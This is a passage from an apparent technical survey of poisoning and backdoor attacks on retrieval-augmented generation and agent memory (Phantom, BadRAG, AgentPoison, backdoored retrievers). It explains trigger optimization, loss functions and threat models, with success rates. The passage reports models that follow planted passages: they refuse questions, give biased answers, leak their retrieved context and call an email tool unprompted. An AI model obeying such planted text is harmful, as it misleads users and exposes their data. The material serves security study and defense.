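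With Llama 3 and Mistral as the language model, the end-to-end success rate was between 91 and 100 percent. It was much lower with Vicuna. On Alzheimer's questions in the medical collection, Vicuna's rate fell from 75 percent with three retrieved documents to 17 percent with ten, although the retriever ranked the planted document first every time. With ten documents, the attack that did not modify the retriever had a slightly higher success rate of 19 percent.

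### A compromised retriever with a clean store

All these attacks need at least one planted text, but in *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026) the attacker supplies only the retriever's weights. The victim then uses them to index a collection that nobody has tampered with. Some collections, such as curated sets of scientific papers, are hard to poison, but an attacker can often obtain a copy and train the retriever against it.

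The attack targets a search agent, which reads what it has retrieved, writes a new query and decides when to stop. The tested system sends the user's original question along with every new query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every round. If the agent sent only its own queries, they might not contain the trigger.

One version of the attack trains the retriever to return irrelevant passages instead of useful evidence. It caused the losses of 18.8 to 30.9 F1 points mentioned earlier. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. On clean questions, the changes after backdoor training ranged from a loss of 1.52 points to a gain of 1.92.

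The larger losses come from comparing questions with and without an inserted trigger, but inserting a stray word might itself do some harm. A smaller test avoided this problem by giving the original and backdoored retrievers the same 90 ordinary questions, which already contained one of the trigger words. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retriever. That word appears in about 0.8 percent of questions in the TriviaQA dataset, so users would set off the backdoor regularly but not often.

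A second version makes the retriever return a particular document that is already in the collection, an article about a cathedral. For at least 99.8 percent of triggered questions, the article appeared in the top three results in every round of the search. The agent's answers got worse and its searches ran about one round longer. But the article also appeared for 1.8 to 2.7 percent of clean questions, while the original retriever never returned it. An operator who counted how often each document appears might well find that odd.

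In a third version, the retriever favours passages that tend to keep the agent searching. At its strongest, this version lengthened searches by 78 to 88 percent, increased the time to an answer by 80 to 126 percent, and lowered F1 by 24 to 29 points.

A backdoored retriever can return only what the store contains. If the attacker hasn't poisoned the store, the backdoor can hide evidence, promote an existing document or waste money, but it can't supply a false claim or an instruction that isn't already there.

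Further training on clean data did not repair the retriever. After five more passes through 27,500 clean examples, the F1 score for triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.5, compared with 25.6 before. The researchers also found that such backdoors can be made harder to detect.

### What the attacker has to control

The attacks differ mainly in what the victim must accept from the attacker. The version of PoisonedRAG that works without access to the retriever is included for comparison.

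| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the victim must do | Poisoned texts in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Texts | Nothing unusual | Five per question |
| Long and colleagues | Training data and texts | Train on the data | 10,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | A trained retriever and texts | Install the retriever and use the texts | Five per selected question |
| Clop and Teglia | Training data and one text | Fine-tune on the data and store the text | One |
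| *Backdoor in the Loop* | A trained retriever | Install it | None |

An attacker who only adds records has to get text into the store and, in the stronger versions of the attack, needs the weights of the victim's encoder. An attacker who supplies the retriever already knows its weights, so the attack doesn't need to transfer to a different encoder. The planted texts can also read naturally, because the attacker has trained the encoder to retrieve them.

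Getting someone to install the backdoored retriever is the difficult part, and none of the experiments tested it. They all start with a victim who has already accepted the attacker's retriever or data. That assumption is plausible, since *DisarmRAG* reports that text encoders make up more than 45 percent of model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) also assumes that developers download retrievers, and studies one that steers a coding assistant towards planted code with security flaws. But the download figure doesn't measure how often people choose encoders from unknown publishers, who would have to compete with well-known ones.

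Existing checks on shared models do little to protect someone who has chosen a backdoored one. The SafeTensors file format stops a model file from running hidden code when it loads, but it does not detect backdoors learned in training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) adds that few publishers sign their models and that no standard integrity check works across platforms. Even a valid signature would confirm only who published the file and that nobody had altered it since.

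An operator who suspects the retriever can simply replace it with one from a trusted source and embed the store again. This completely removes a backdoor in the weights. Any poisoned texts would remain in the store, however, and the new encoder might still rank some of them highly for questions they closely match.

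## Passages fitted to a chosen trigger: Phantom and BadRAG, mid-2024

Phantom and BadRAG only add text to the store, and their triggers are ordinary names or topics, such as a phone brand or a politician. An unmodified encoder has no special response to such a trigger, so the attacker finds where queries that mention it are in the embedding space, then builds a passage whose embedding is close to theirs.

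Phantom and BadRAG fit a passage to a chosen subject, so it should come up for any query that mentions that subject, including queries the attacker never saw. This affects a wider range of queries than PoisonedRAG but a narrower range than corpus poisoning. Phantom and BadRAG both assume white-box access to the encoder.

### Two ways to fit a passage

The attacker starts with a set of sample queries and adds the trigger to a copy of each. The passage should be close to the copies and far from the originals. Phantom's loss is the difference between two averages:

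L = mean of E_q(q) · E_p(p) − mean of E_q(q + t) · E_p(p)

Here p is the passage, q + t is a query with the trigger added, and both averages run over the same sample queries. The attacker uses HotFlip's estimates to swap tokens in the passage to minimize L.

As in corpus poisoning, the averages reduce to a single target vector. The loss equals −d · E_p(p), where d is the average embedding of the triggered queries minus the average embedding of the originals. This is the average shift that the trigger causes, and the passage's embedding should point the same way. If a trigger hardly moves queries, d is short, and the attacker can do little to make the passage match triggered queries better than the originals.

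BadRAG instead uses the contrastive loss that normally trains an encoder, but keeps the encoder fixed and changes the passage:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s_i)) ]

Here s⁺ is the passage's similarity to a triggered query, and s_i is its similarity to benign query i. The attacker averages this loss over the triggered queries.

The two losses treat benign queries differently. Suppose the trigger is a phone brand and the passage currently has these similarities to three benign queries:

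| Benign query | Similarity to the passage | Share of the downward push, Phantom | Share of the downward push, BadRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a rival phone | 4 | 33% | 84% |
| About a laptop | 2 | 33% | 11% |
| About gardening | 1 | 33% | 4% |

Phantom's loss pushes all three similarities down equally. BadRAG's loss pushes each one down in proportion to exp(s_i), so it acts mostly on the query about the rival phone, which is the most likely to retrieve the passage by accident. The gardening query was unlikely to retrieve it anyway. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived this weighting for image encoders. It also applies to text retrieval because it depends only on the similarity scores, not on how the system produces them.

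The scale of the similarity scores determines how uneven the shares are. If the three similarities were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, BadRAG's shares would be 39, 32 and 29 percent, close to Phantom's. An encoder's training loss has a temperature to adjust this scale, but BadRAG's formula has none, so it uses the encoder's scores at their original scale. Wang and Liu show that at a very high temperature the contrastive loss turns into a simple difference like Phantom's.

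In their image experiments, the simple difference performed much worse than the contrastive loss, but it became competitive once they applied it only to the hardest wrong examples. They were training whole encoders, so this doesn't show which loss is better for fitting one passage. An attacker using Phantom's loss could probably benefit similarly from choosing sample queries on subjects close to the trigger.

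The contrastive loss's gradient with respect to similarity also shrinks as the passage improves. If the triggered query's similarity is 6 in the example above, the gradient is 14 percent of its maximum. The corresponding gradient of Phantom's loss stays the same however wide the similarity gap becomes.

Neither loss includes the real passages in the store. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves both losses unchanged, so they reward a gap between a passage's similarity to triggered queries and its similarity to benign ones, not a high rank. A passage could score 2 with triggered queries and −3 with benign ones and still rank below real passages that score 4. Only a retrieval test can show whether the gap is large enough for the passage to be retrieved.

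### Why repeating the trigger fails

Phantom tested a simpler approach, which was to repeat the trigger word throughout a document and then add the instruction meant for the language model. It tried this with three triggers, and none of the documents reached the top five in any run.

The team attributes this to well-trained retrievers responding to a query's overall meaning, not to the presence of one word. A question about the price of an Xbox is about prices as well as Xboxes, and a large document store probably has real passages that match both. The instruction at the end presumably also pulls the document's embedding away from the subject. Copying the question works for PoisonedRAG because its attacker knows the whole question, whereas Phantom's attacker knows only one word or name in it.

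### Covering a topic with many keywords

Phantom ties its document to one name. BadRAG also tries to cover whole topics, which people can mention in many different words. For a political party, Xue and colleagues collected frequent terms from news outlets and Wikipedia, including politicians' names and slogans. These terms shift query embeddings in different directions, so one passage can't be close to all the queries.

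On the circle used earlier, suppose three keywords move queries to 100, 110 and 200 degrees. A passage at 105 degrees has a cosine above 0.99 with the first two but −0.09 with the last, which needs a passage of its own. BadRAG finds such groupings automatically:

1. The attacker fits a separate passage to each keyword.
2. A clustering algorithm groups passages whose embeddings are close together.
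3. In each group, the attacker takes the passage at the centre and refits it to all of the group's keywords at once.

With ten merged passages, retrieval succeeded for 98.2 percent of triggered queries. Without merging, it succeeded for 29.6 percent with ten passages and 71.5 percent with 200.

### How often the passages came up

Xue and colleagues tested BadRAG on three question sets, using keywords for a political topic as triggers. The table gives the percentage of queries that retrieved at least one poisoned passage.

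| Retriever | Question set | Triggered queries, top 1 | Triggered queries, top 10 | Benign queries, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Natural Questions | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.43 |
| Contriever | MS MARCO | 98.7 | 99.1 | 0.12 |
| Contriever | SQuAD | 99.8 | 100 | 0.54 |
| DPR | Natural Questions | 13.9 | 16.9 | 0.11 |
| DPR | MS MARCO | 22.8 | 35.7 | 0.29 |
| DPR | SQuAD | 21.6 | 42.9 | 0.11 |
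| ANCE | Natural Questions | 61.6 | 74.9 | 0.18 |
| ANCE | MS MARCO | 16.3 | 29.6 | 0.09 |
| ANCE | SQuAD | 63.9 | 81.5 | 0.35 |

The headline rate of 98.2 percent was therefore measured on Contriever, the retriever that Ben-Tov and Sharif found abnormally vulnerable. With DPR on the same questions, a poisoned passage ranked first for only 13.9 percent of triggered queries.

Xue and colleagues describe ten passages as 0.04 percent of the store. That figure is right for SQuAD, which has 23,215 passages, and roughly right for the small Wikipedia collections in their tests of opinion. But their Natural Questions store has 2.6 million passages, so the ten passages the attacker needed there make up only about 0.0004 percent, a hundredth of the stated share.

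The triggered queries in this test are less convincing. Xue and colleagues made them by inserting keywords at random places in existing questions, so a question about biology might contain an unrelated political term. Few real passages would match both the question and the term, which probably makes the poisoned passage easier to retrieve than it would be for a real question about politics.

Phantom avoided this problem by testing on real queries that already contained the trigger. Its main tests planted a single document in MS MARCO, which has more than eight million passages. Retrieval succeeded if that document appeared in the top five results. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for three triggers.

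| Trigger | Contriever | Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 89.3 | 52.0 | 63.3 |
| Netflix | 97.3 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| LeBron James | 96.0 | 93.3 | 38.0 |

Each run used only 25 queries per trigger, and the team averaged the results of three runs. When the team raised the number of queries to 75 per trigger for three triggers with Contriever, the success rates changed by less than three percentage points.

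Contriever is the easiest target in both sets of results, but the attacks were tested on different queries and cut-offs, so the rates don't show which attack is stronger. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) later compared poisoning attacks more systematically.

### Which triggers worked poorly

Phantom names thirteen triggers across its experiments, mostly brands and celebrities. Of the three in the table, "LeBron James" was the worst with DPR but by far the best with the further-trained Contriever. A trigger's effectiveness depends on the retriever because each encoder gives it a different amount of influence over a query's embedding.

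Most of these triggers worked well with the original Contriever, but they are not typical words. In a separate test, the team tried 198 triggers from the vocabulary of MS MARCO queries and called a trigger viable if the attack succeeded more than once. Only about half met even that lenient standard. The high rates for famous brands are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work for an attacker who needs one particular word.

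The team explains the failures geometrically. For a trigger to work, some point in the embedding space must outrank the k-th real passage for triggered queries but not for benign ones. If a word barely changes a query's embedding, no such point exists. To predict which triggers would work, the team measured the distance between the average embedding of 50 queries with the trigger and that of 50 without it. This is essentially the length of d, the average push in Phantom's loss. The distance predicted success reasonably well, especially when it was very short or very long, and measuring it requires neither the victim's store nor a trial attack.

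The attack sometimes failed even when retrieval succeeded. On HotpotQA with the trigger "basketball", the poisoned document reached the top five results for 89.3 percent of queries, but the language model gave the biased answer for only 62.7 percent.

### Phantom's effects on the answers

A Phantom document contains text fitted to the retriever, an instruction to the language model, and sometimes extra text optimized to make the model obey. Optimizing this extra text requires access to the language model's weights as well as the retriever's. The team tested the attack with several goals on seven language models across its main and supplementary experiments.

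One goal was to make the model refuse to answer. With "Netflix" as the trigger, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 12.0 to 93.3 percent. Some of the other high rates reflect a smaller increase, because the two Gemma models already refused about half of these questions without an attack. With "Spotify" as the trigger, the retriever returned the planted document every time, but the larger Gemma model's refusal rate rose only from 57.3 to 66.7 percent.

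In the test of biased answers, the attack succeeded if the model opened its answer with a fixed statement of dislike for the brand or person. No model did this without the attack. With it, the rate ranged from 80.0 to 96.0 percent across four models and three triggers. Llama 3 and the smaller Gemma followed the plain instruction, but Vicuna and the larger Gemma often ignored it. Adding the optimized text raised the rates for those two by almost 40 percentage points on average.

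With Llama 3 as the model and "LeBron James" as the trigger, the biased answer appeared in 96.0 percent of cases. This matched the retrieval rate, so the planted document seems to have biased the answer whenever the retriever returned it. Retrieving more documents sometimes weakened the attack. When the retriever returned ten documents instead of five, the smaller Gemma model's rate of biased answers for the same trigger fell from 90.7 to 73.3 percent, although the planted document was retrieved slightly more often.

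The attack worked less well on the larger commercial models of the time. The team couldn't optimize text against them, so it used only the plain instruction to refuse. GPT-3.5 refused 50.7 to 68.0 percent of triggered queries, and GPT-4 refused 10.7 to 25.3 percent. The results include no refusal rates without the attack, so it isn't clear how many of these refusals the planted document caused.

Other documents made models print the passages the retriever had supplied. Vicuna reproduced far more of this text than Llama 3 or Gemma. In a related test, Llama 3 called an email tool without the user asking it to in up to 64.0 percent of cases.

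### Turning a model's caution against it

BadRAG causes refusals through a different mechanism. Developers train language models to avoid revealing private information, and Xue and colleagues exploited this by planting passages that led the model to treat its retrieved context as private. The model then declined to answer, and its refusal appeared justified.

On Natural Questions, GPT-4's refusal rate rose from 0.01 to 74.6 percent and its accuracy fell from 92.6 to 19.1 percent. The two changes are almost the same size, so most of the lost accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers. Llama 2 refused 82.9 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 99.5 percent. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude's rate to its stronger safety training, which is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

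In BadRAG, a plain instruction to ignore the context produced refusals only 2.38 percent of the time. Phantom's plain instruction had little success with GPT-4 either. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that GPT-4 was good at ignoring planted instructions and much worse at resisting a false privacy warning. A defence that looks only for commands in retrieved text could miss such a warning, because it is phrased as a statement.

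### Tilting opinion with true facts

Xue and colleagues also tried to change the tone of answers without planting anything false. They collected real news articles critical of a subject, filtered them, and used the material in passages fitted to the trigger. They did the same with favourable articles to elicit praise. A fact-checker might find nothing wrong with any single claim, because the bias comes from what the attacker leaves out.

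ChatGPT wrote 300 open-ended requests about each topic, such as a request to analyze a politician's policy, and then rated the tone of the answers. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that ChatGPT rated negative or positive. The attacker planted ten passages, and the negative and positive attacks were separate tests.

| Topic | Negative, clean store | Negative, critical passages added | Positive, clean store | Positive, favourable passages added |
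|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.22 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 94.8 |
| TikTok | 3.01 | 79.2 | 61.9 | 91.0 |
| "Chinese" | 0.00 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 95.2 |

Openly hostile passages written for the attack produced negative answers about Trump only 4.19 percent of the time. Xue and colleagues think GPT-4 recognized these passages as malicious but had no reason to suspect real reporting. The slant also barely affected the measured quality of the answers. ChatGPT's average rating of the answers about Trump fell from 7.56 to 7.31 on a ten-point scale.

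ChatGPT rated each answer from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative, so these rates don't measure how negative the answers were. The rise from 0.22 to 72.0 percent could consist largely of answers that moved from slightly favourable to slightly critical.

GPT-4 resisted giving negative answers about "Chinese" much more than about the other topics. Xue and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more material on race during training than on a recent company like TikTok. But favourable passages raised GPT-4's share of positive answers on the same topic from 51.6 to 95.2 percent. This one-sided resistance fits better with safety training against disparaging ethnic groups than with settled views from the training data.

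### The test on Chat with RTX

The Phantom team also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA application that runs RAG over files on the user's own computer. NVIDIA does not disclose which retriever it uses, so the team fitted its documents to Contriever and hoped they would also work on NVIDIA's retriever. The application's language model was a version of Mistral.

With the application's default collection of gaming articles, the planted document ranked first for questions about the Xbox, and Mistral gave the hostile answer. In another test, the team loaded about 50,000 Enron emails and chose "credit" as the trigger. When a question contained that word, the model printed the emails in its context. It did not print them for a question about financial tips that lacked the word.

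These tests show that a planted document can work in a real product whose retriever the attacker hasn't seen. They don't show how often, because the paper gives examples but no success rates. Transfer was poor in the paper's other tests, where a passage fitted to Contriever reached the top five in 16 percent of cases with a further-trained version of Contriever and never with DPR or ANCE. Chat with RTX may use a retriever similar to Contriever, and its default gaming collection is small, so the planted document had few competitors.

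The application also printed the emails for the person who had asked the question, who in this case owned the computer and the files, so printing them was not the same as stealing them. An attacker benefits only if they can see the answer or ask the triggered question themselves, or if the model can send the text elsewhere. The test with the email tool is therefore more worrying than the disclosure alone.

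### Is a natural trigger stealthy?

The main advantage of a natural trigger is that users supply it themselves. The query looks normal, so a filter on incoming queries has nothing unusual to detect. The same is true of retriever backdoors with everyday triggers, such as the word "author" in *Backdoor in the Loop*.

But every user who mentions the subject may see the result, and the attacker can't choose those users. If an assistant refuses every question about Netflix or announces that it hates LeBron James, users will probably report it within hours. A moderately critical answer about a politician is much harder to notice because the user has no unpoisoned answer to compare it with. BadRAG's selected facts therefore suit a natural trigger better than most of Phantom's goals do.

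Accidental retrievals add to the exposure. Phantom measures retrieval only for triggered queries, but BadRAG's results allow an estimate of the accidental ones. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 queries a day and 50 of them mention the topic. At BadRAG's top-10 rates for Contriever on Natural Questions, poisoned passages would come up for about 50 triggered queries and 43 benign ones. Nearly half of the retrievals would be accidental, even at a rate of 0.43 percent for benign queries, because benign queries are so much more common. An operator who checked which queries had retrieved the passages would see a strange mixture of subjects.

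*BadNL* (2020) reports a similar trade-off for text classifiers, where common trigger words are harder to detect but set off the backdoor by accident in clean text. A narrower trigger might reduce these accidental activations. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which trained backdoors into language models, one-word triggers set off the backdoor on 0.8 to 1.2 percent of benign queries, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 percent for two-word combinations. The attack succeeded more than 94 percent of the time in every configuration. Two-word triggers may help less with a fitted passage, because the combination would have to move the query's embedding far enough from the embeddings of queries that contain only one of the words.

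Defenders can also use the close link between trigger and passage to detect an attack. Xue and colleagues propose hiding one token of the query at a time and measuring how much the query's similarity to the retrieved passage drops. A large drop suggests that the hidden token caused the retrieval. The test separated triggered from benign queries well when the trigger was one token. For two-token triggers, the defender had to hide two tokens at once, and hiding too many made benign queries look suspicious.

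Real questions could be harder to separate than the ones in that test. If someone inserts a political term into a biology question, hiding the term leaves the biology question intact. But if a user asks what Netflix costs, hiding "Netflix" removes the subject of the question, so its similarity to legitimate passages about Netflix would probably drop sharply too.

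## AgentPoison, July 2024: optimizing the trigger itself

An attacker who relies on a natural trigger word has to accept however far that word moves a query's embedding. In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues instead search for a string that moves query embeddings a long way, then put it in both the key of the poisoned record and the later query meant to retrieve it.

This works because agents typically use one encoder for both queries and keys, whereas DPR has a separate encoder for each. If the trigger is strong enough, any text that contains it maps to the same part of the embedding space. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary task with the trigger added as the record's key, without fitting it to the query token by token.

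The attacker needs a string that affects the embedding more than the rest of the text does. If the string has little effect, the poisoned key stays close to its original task, and a query about another task retrieves benign records even when it contains the same string.

### The threat model

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a few records to the agent's memory or document store and has white-box access to the encoder. They argue that adding records is realistic when an outside company hosts the memory, or when the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

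AgentPoison reports that planted records made up less than 0.1 percent of the store in every test. That is correct for the driving agent (20 records among about 23,000) and for a question-answering agent (four among 10,000). But the healthcare agent's memory held only about 700 records, so its two planted records made up about 0.3 percent.

The search also needs the cluster centers of the benign keys, which these assumptions leave out. An attacker who can add records but not read them has to estimate those centers from similar data. This is probably easy if the memory comes from a published dataset, as the driving agent's does, and harder if it holds a company's private records.

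The attacker has two goals, which restate the conditions for a retrieval backdoor in terms of what the agent does:

maximize P[ LLM(q + t, R(q + t)) = a* ]

maximize P[ LLM(q, R(q)) = a_q ]

Here q is a random benign query, t is the trigger, and R gives the k records the poisoned store returns. LLM(…) is the action the language model outputs given the query and the records. The attacker wants the target action a* when the trigger is present and the proper action a_q when it is absent. The target action was a sudden stop for the driving agent and deleting a patient's data for the healthcare agent.

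### What the poisoned record teaches

Each record pairs a task with a solution, and Chen and colleagues describe two ways to write the solution. The direct way is to replace the correct solution with the target action. They used this for the healthcare and question-answering agents, but note that someone checking the records could easily spot the replacement.

The other way leaves every solution correct, so a reviewer who checked each decision would find no mistakes. The attacker picks real driving records in which stopping was the right decision and adds the trigger to the description of the situation. When the retriever returns several of these records together, they all contain the trigger and end in a stop, so the model may treat the trigger as a reason to stop. The method needs benign records that already contain the target action, so it can't teach an action that would never be correct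 for the agent to take.

### The four losses

The probabilities in the two goals are hard to optimize directly. Small changes to an embedding usually leave the list of retrieved records unchanged, but occasionally one changes it abruptly, so there is no smooth gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues instead use four losses, each of which is better when lower. The attacker computes them after adding a candidate trigger to each query in a sample Q.

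The **uniqueness loss** measures how far the triggered queries are from the benign records:

L_uni = −(1/(N|Q|)) Σ_n Σ_q |E(q + t) − c_n|

E is the encoder, and c_1 to c_N are the cluster centres of the benign keys. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the average distance grows.

The **compactness loss** measures how widely the triggered queries are spread around their mean embedding m:

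L_cpt = (1/|Q|) Σ_q |E(q + t) − m|

The **target action loss** is the average probability that the language model gives to the attacker's action, with a minus sign:

L_tar = −(1/|Q|) Σ_q p(a* | q + t, R(q + t))

The **coherence loss** measures how poorly a small language model predicts the triggered query, whose T tokens are w_1 to w_T:

L_coh = −(1/T) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))

This is the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier.

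Uniqueness and compactness form the objective, and the other two losses are constraints:

minimize L_uni + λ L_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

The weight λ sets how much compactness counts, and each η is a limit. A trigger therefore has to read well enough and cause the target action often enough, but doing better than these limits doesn't improve the objective. None of the losses measures the agent's behaviour on benign queries, which the attack preserves only indirectly, by keeping the poisoned keys far from the benign ones.

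The coherence loss averages over the whole query, so the same trigger raises it much less in a long query than in a short one. Suppose the model gives each normal token a probability of 1/20 and each of five trigger tokens 1/5,000. Adding the trigger raises the perplexity from 20 to about 26 in a query with 95 normal tokens, but to 316 in a query with five.

The attacker can compute uniqueness and compactness with the encoder alone, without the language model or the poisoned records. The target action loss requires the language model's probabilities, which a closed commercial model may not provide. In that case the attacker can instead count how often the model produces the target action. Chen and colleagues prove a very loose bound on how many samples this takes. Even for the simplest class of functions it covers, the bound is about 89,000 samples to bring the error below 0.1 with 95 percent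 confidence.

The count also differs from the average probability, and is closer to what the attacker wants. If a model gives the target action a 60 percent chance on every query and always picks the most likely action, the average probability is 0.6 but the count is 100 percent.

### Comparing triggers on the circle

Suppose the benign records at 0 and 40 degrees on the earlier circle are also the two cluster centres. The attacker tries each trigger on two sample queries. Trigger A sends them to 60 and 100 degrees, and trigger B sends them to 150 and 160. Triggers C and D are examples where only one of the two losses is low.

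The attacker makes one poisoned record from the query at the larger angle, so the record's key is at that angle too. That query always retrieves the record because its text is identical to the key. The query at the smaller angle is the real test, since it may not retrieve the record. The last column of the table shows whether the benign query at 10 degrees also retrieves it at k = 2.

| Trigger | Triggered queries at | Uniqueness | Compactness | Sum, with λ = 1 | Top record for the query at the smaller angle | Poisoned record in top two for the benign query |
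|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60° and 100° | −0.97 | 0.34 | −0.63 | Benign, at 40° | No |
| B | 150° and 160° | −1.82 | 0.09 | −1.73 | Poisoned | No |
| C | 130° and 270° | −1.61 | 0.94 | −0.67 | Benign, at 40° | No |
| D | 15° and 25° | −0.35 | 0.09 | −0.26 | Poisoned | Yes |

With trigger A, the query at 60 degrees is closer to the benign record at 40 (cosine 0.94) than to the poisoned one at 100 (0.77), so it retrieves the benign record. The attacker could instead make the poisoned record from the query at 60 degrees. The query at 100 would then retrieve it, but with k = 2, so would a benign query at 40 degrees.

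Trigger B works. The query at 150 degrees has a cosine of 0.98 with the poisoned record and −0.34 with the nearer benign record. The benign query at 10 degrees is far from the poisoned record.

Trigger C moves both queries far from the benign records but in different directions, so a record made from one is no use for the other. Trigger D keeps the queries together but leaves them among the benign records, so ordinary queries also retrieve the poisoned record. Only trigger B has low values for both losses, and its sum is by far the lowest.

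Compactness matters even more when all k retrieved records have to be poisoned, because the attacker then needs at least k poisoned records closer to the query than any benign record. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the driving agent, the rate of fully poisoned retrievals fell from 80.0 percent to 57.4 percent without the uniqueness loss and to 63.0 percent without the compactness loss.

### Where the losses and retrieval can disagree

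Uniqueness averages the distance to all the benign centres, but a single benign record close to the query can be enough to outrank the poisoned one. Suppose the centres are at 0, 20, 40 and 190 degrees on a unit circle. A trigger that sends every query to 190 degrees, on top of a benign cluster, has a uniqueness loss of −1.48. A trigger that sends them to 110 degrees, at least 70 degrees from every centre, has a loss of −1.37. Lower loss counts as better, so the formula ranks the first trigger higher even though it is worse.

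Both retrieval losses also use straight-line distance, while the agent ranks records by cosine. The two measures give the same ranking if all vectors have the same length. Otherwise, a trigger could lower the uniqueness loss just by lengthening the query's vector. For example, a query vector of length 3 at 20 degrees has a loss of −2.09, which is lower than trigger B's, but its direction is still halfway between those of the two benign records, so its cosines with them haven't changed. An encoder that gives every vector length 1 prevents this.

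The formulas allow these cases, but Chen and colleagues do not report any such failures. An embedding space with hundreds of dimensions has far more empty directions than a circle, so a trigger that is far from the benign records on average is less likely to be very close to some of them.

### How the search works

The search changes the trigger one token at a time:

1. A language model writes starting strings that suit the agent's task.
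2. The attacker picks a random position in the string and uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist tokens that should lower the objective.
3. The attacker samples from the shortlist, favouring tokens that keep the query coherent, and discards those that do badly on the target action.
4. The attacker keeps the replacements that improve the objective most and repeats the process.

The search uses looser constraints than the formal problem. A good limit on coherence depends heavily on the data, so Chen and colleagues use the sampling step instead of a fixed cut-off. Early in the search, few candidates meet the limit on the target action, so a candidate also passes if it does no worse than the string from the previous round.

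Chen and colleagues call this a beam search, which normally keeps several candidates from round to round so that one poor early choice doesn't decide the outcome. The final version of their paper lists a beam size of one, which makes the search greedy.

The paper also contains several sign errors that could confuse readers. Both the July 2024 preprint and the published NeurIPS version define retrieval as selecting the k keys with the "minimum" cosine similarity to the query, but the intended word must be "maximum". With trigger B, the poisoned record has a cosine of −0.87 with the benign query at 10 degrees, the lowest of the three records, so a retriever that followed this definition would return it for that query.

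Similarly, the last step of the published algorithm selects the candidates with the highest loss among those that improve, although the aim is to minimize it. The listed limit on the target action loss is positive, but that loss can never exceed zero, so every candidate would pass. Chen and colleagues report that most early candidates failed this constraint, so their code presumably differed from the published algorithm. These errors don't affect the idea behind the attack, but anyone reproducing the results from the text alone would have to guess the corrections.

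### Who puts the trigger into the query?

A user has no reason to type an optimized string, and Chen and colleagues don't explain in AgentPoison's threat model how the string gets into the query. They write that they follow the standard assumption of earlier backdoor attacks, including BadChain, where Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the user's prompt.

This is a demanding assumption, because the attacker needs access to both the store and the query. Someone who can edit queries could often just insert a malicious instruction. But splitting the attack leaves only a short, harmless-looking string in the query, which a filter that looks for instructions would probably miss.

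Later work tried to remove one or both requirements. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, argue that attackers often have no privileged access to an agent's memory or to other users' queries. Their attacker is an ordinary user who shares the agent's memory with other users and gets the agent to write the poisoned records itself. The trigger is a term that the victim's queries already contain, such as a patient's ID number, so the attacker doesn't need to insert a string. Far fewer people would set off this trigger than one based on a brand or a politician. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, also plant their text through conversation, in a single interaction, and use the topic of later queries as the trigger.

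Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, kept the optimized trigger, with modified versions of AgentPoison's retrieval losses, and listed several ways it could reach a query:

- The attacker hides the trigger in a web page, document or email that the user asks the agent to read.
- The attacker bases the trigger on the victim's habits, so that the victim is likely to encounter or use it.
- The attacker sends the triggered query personally.

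Hiding the trigger in a document seems the most plausible of these for an attack on a stranger, but it works only if the agent includes the document's text in its memory query. If the agent embeds only the user's request, such as a request to summarize a page, the trigger never reaches the retriever. Even if the agent embeds the whole page, the trigger has to outweigh far more text than in a short query.

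An attacker has reason to send the query themselves only when the harm falls on someone else. An attacker with an account on a hospital's agent could use a triggered query to delete another person's data, but triggering the driving agent would stop the attacker's own car.

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, also consider control over users' queries unrealistic. They place the trigger in an instructional prompt, which is reusable text that people copy from sites such as GitHub and Reddit into their own queries. The attack is meant to work only if the query also mentions a chosen subject, such as a disease, so the user supplies both parts of the trigger. Chaturvedi and colleagues wrongly cite PoisonedRAG and BadRAG as attacks that modify queries; both leave the query unchanged. Their objection applies much better to AgentPoison.

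### Choosing between an optimized and a natural trigger

*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) uses natural triggers, so the attacker has to wait for users to type the chosen name or phrase.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes the compromise in choosing a trigger phrase, which has to be common among the intended victims and rare among everyone else. Using a request for references as the trigger, for instance, would mostly affect people using research assistants. The paper's attack hides a backdoor in the file that formats a model's input, so it doesn't involve retrieval, but the attacker faces the same choice.

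An optimized trigger avoids this compromise because it doesn't have to be common. The attacker can choose a string that almost nobody would write and, if they can insert it into a query, decide when to attack and whom to target. But a defender can look for the string in the query.

The coherence constraint makes the string harder to notice but may also make it more likely to appear in ordinary input. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the driving agent's trigger while keeping its meaning, all the retrieved records were still poisoned in 66.0 percent of tests, compared with 80.0 percent for the exact string. The encoder therefore responded partly to the trigger's meaning, so a passenger who wrote something similar might set off the attack by accident.

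## What AgentPoison's experiments showed

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison on three agents that other researchers had built.

| Agent | Task | Records in the store | Poisoned records | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | Plans a car's movements | About 23,000 past driving situations | 20 | 250 |
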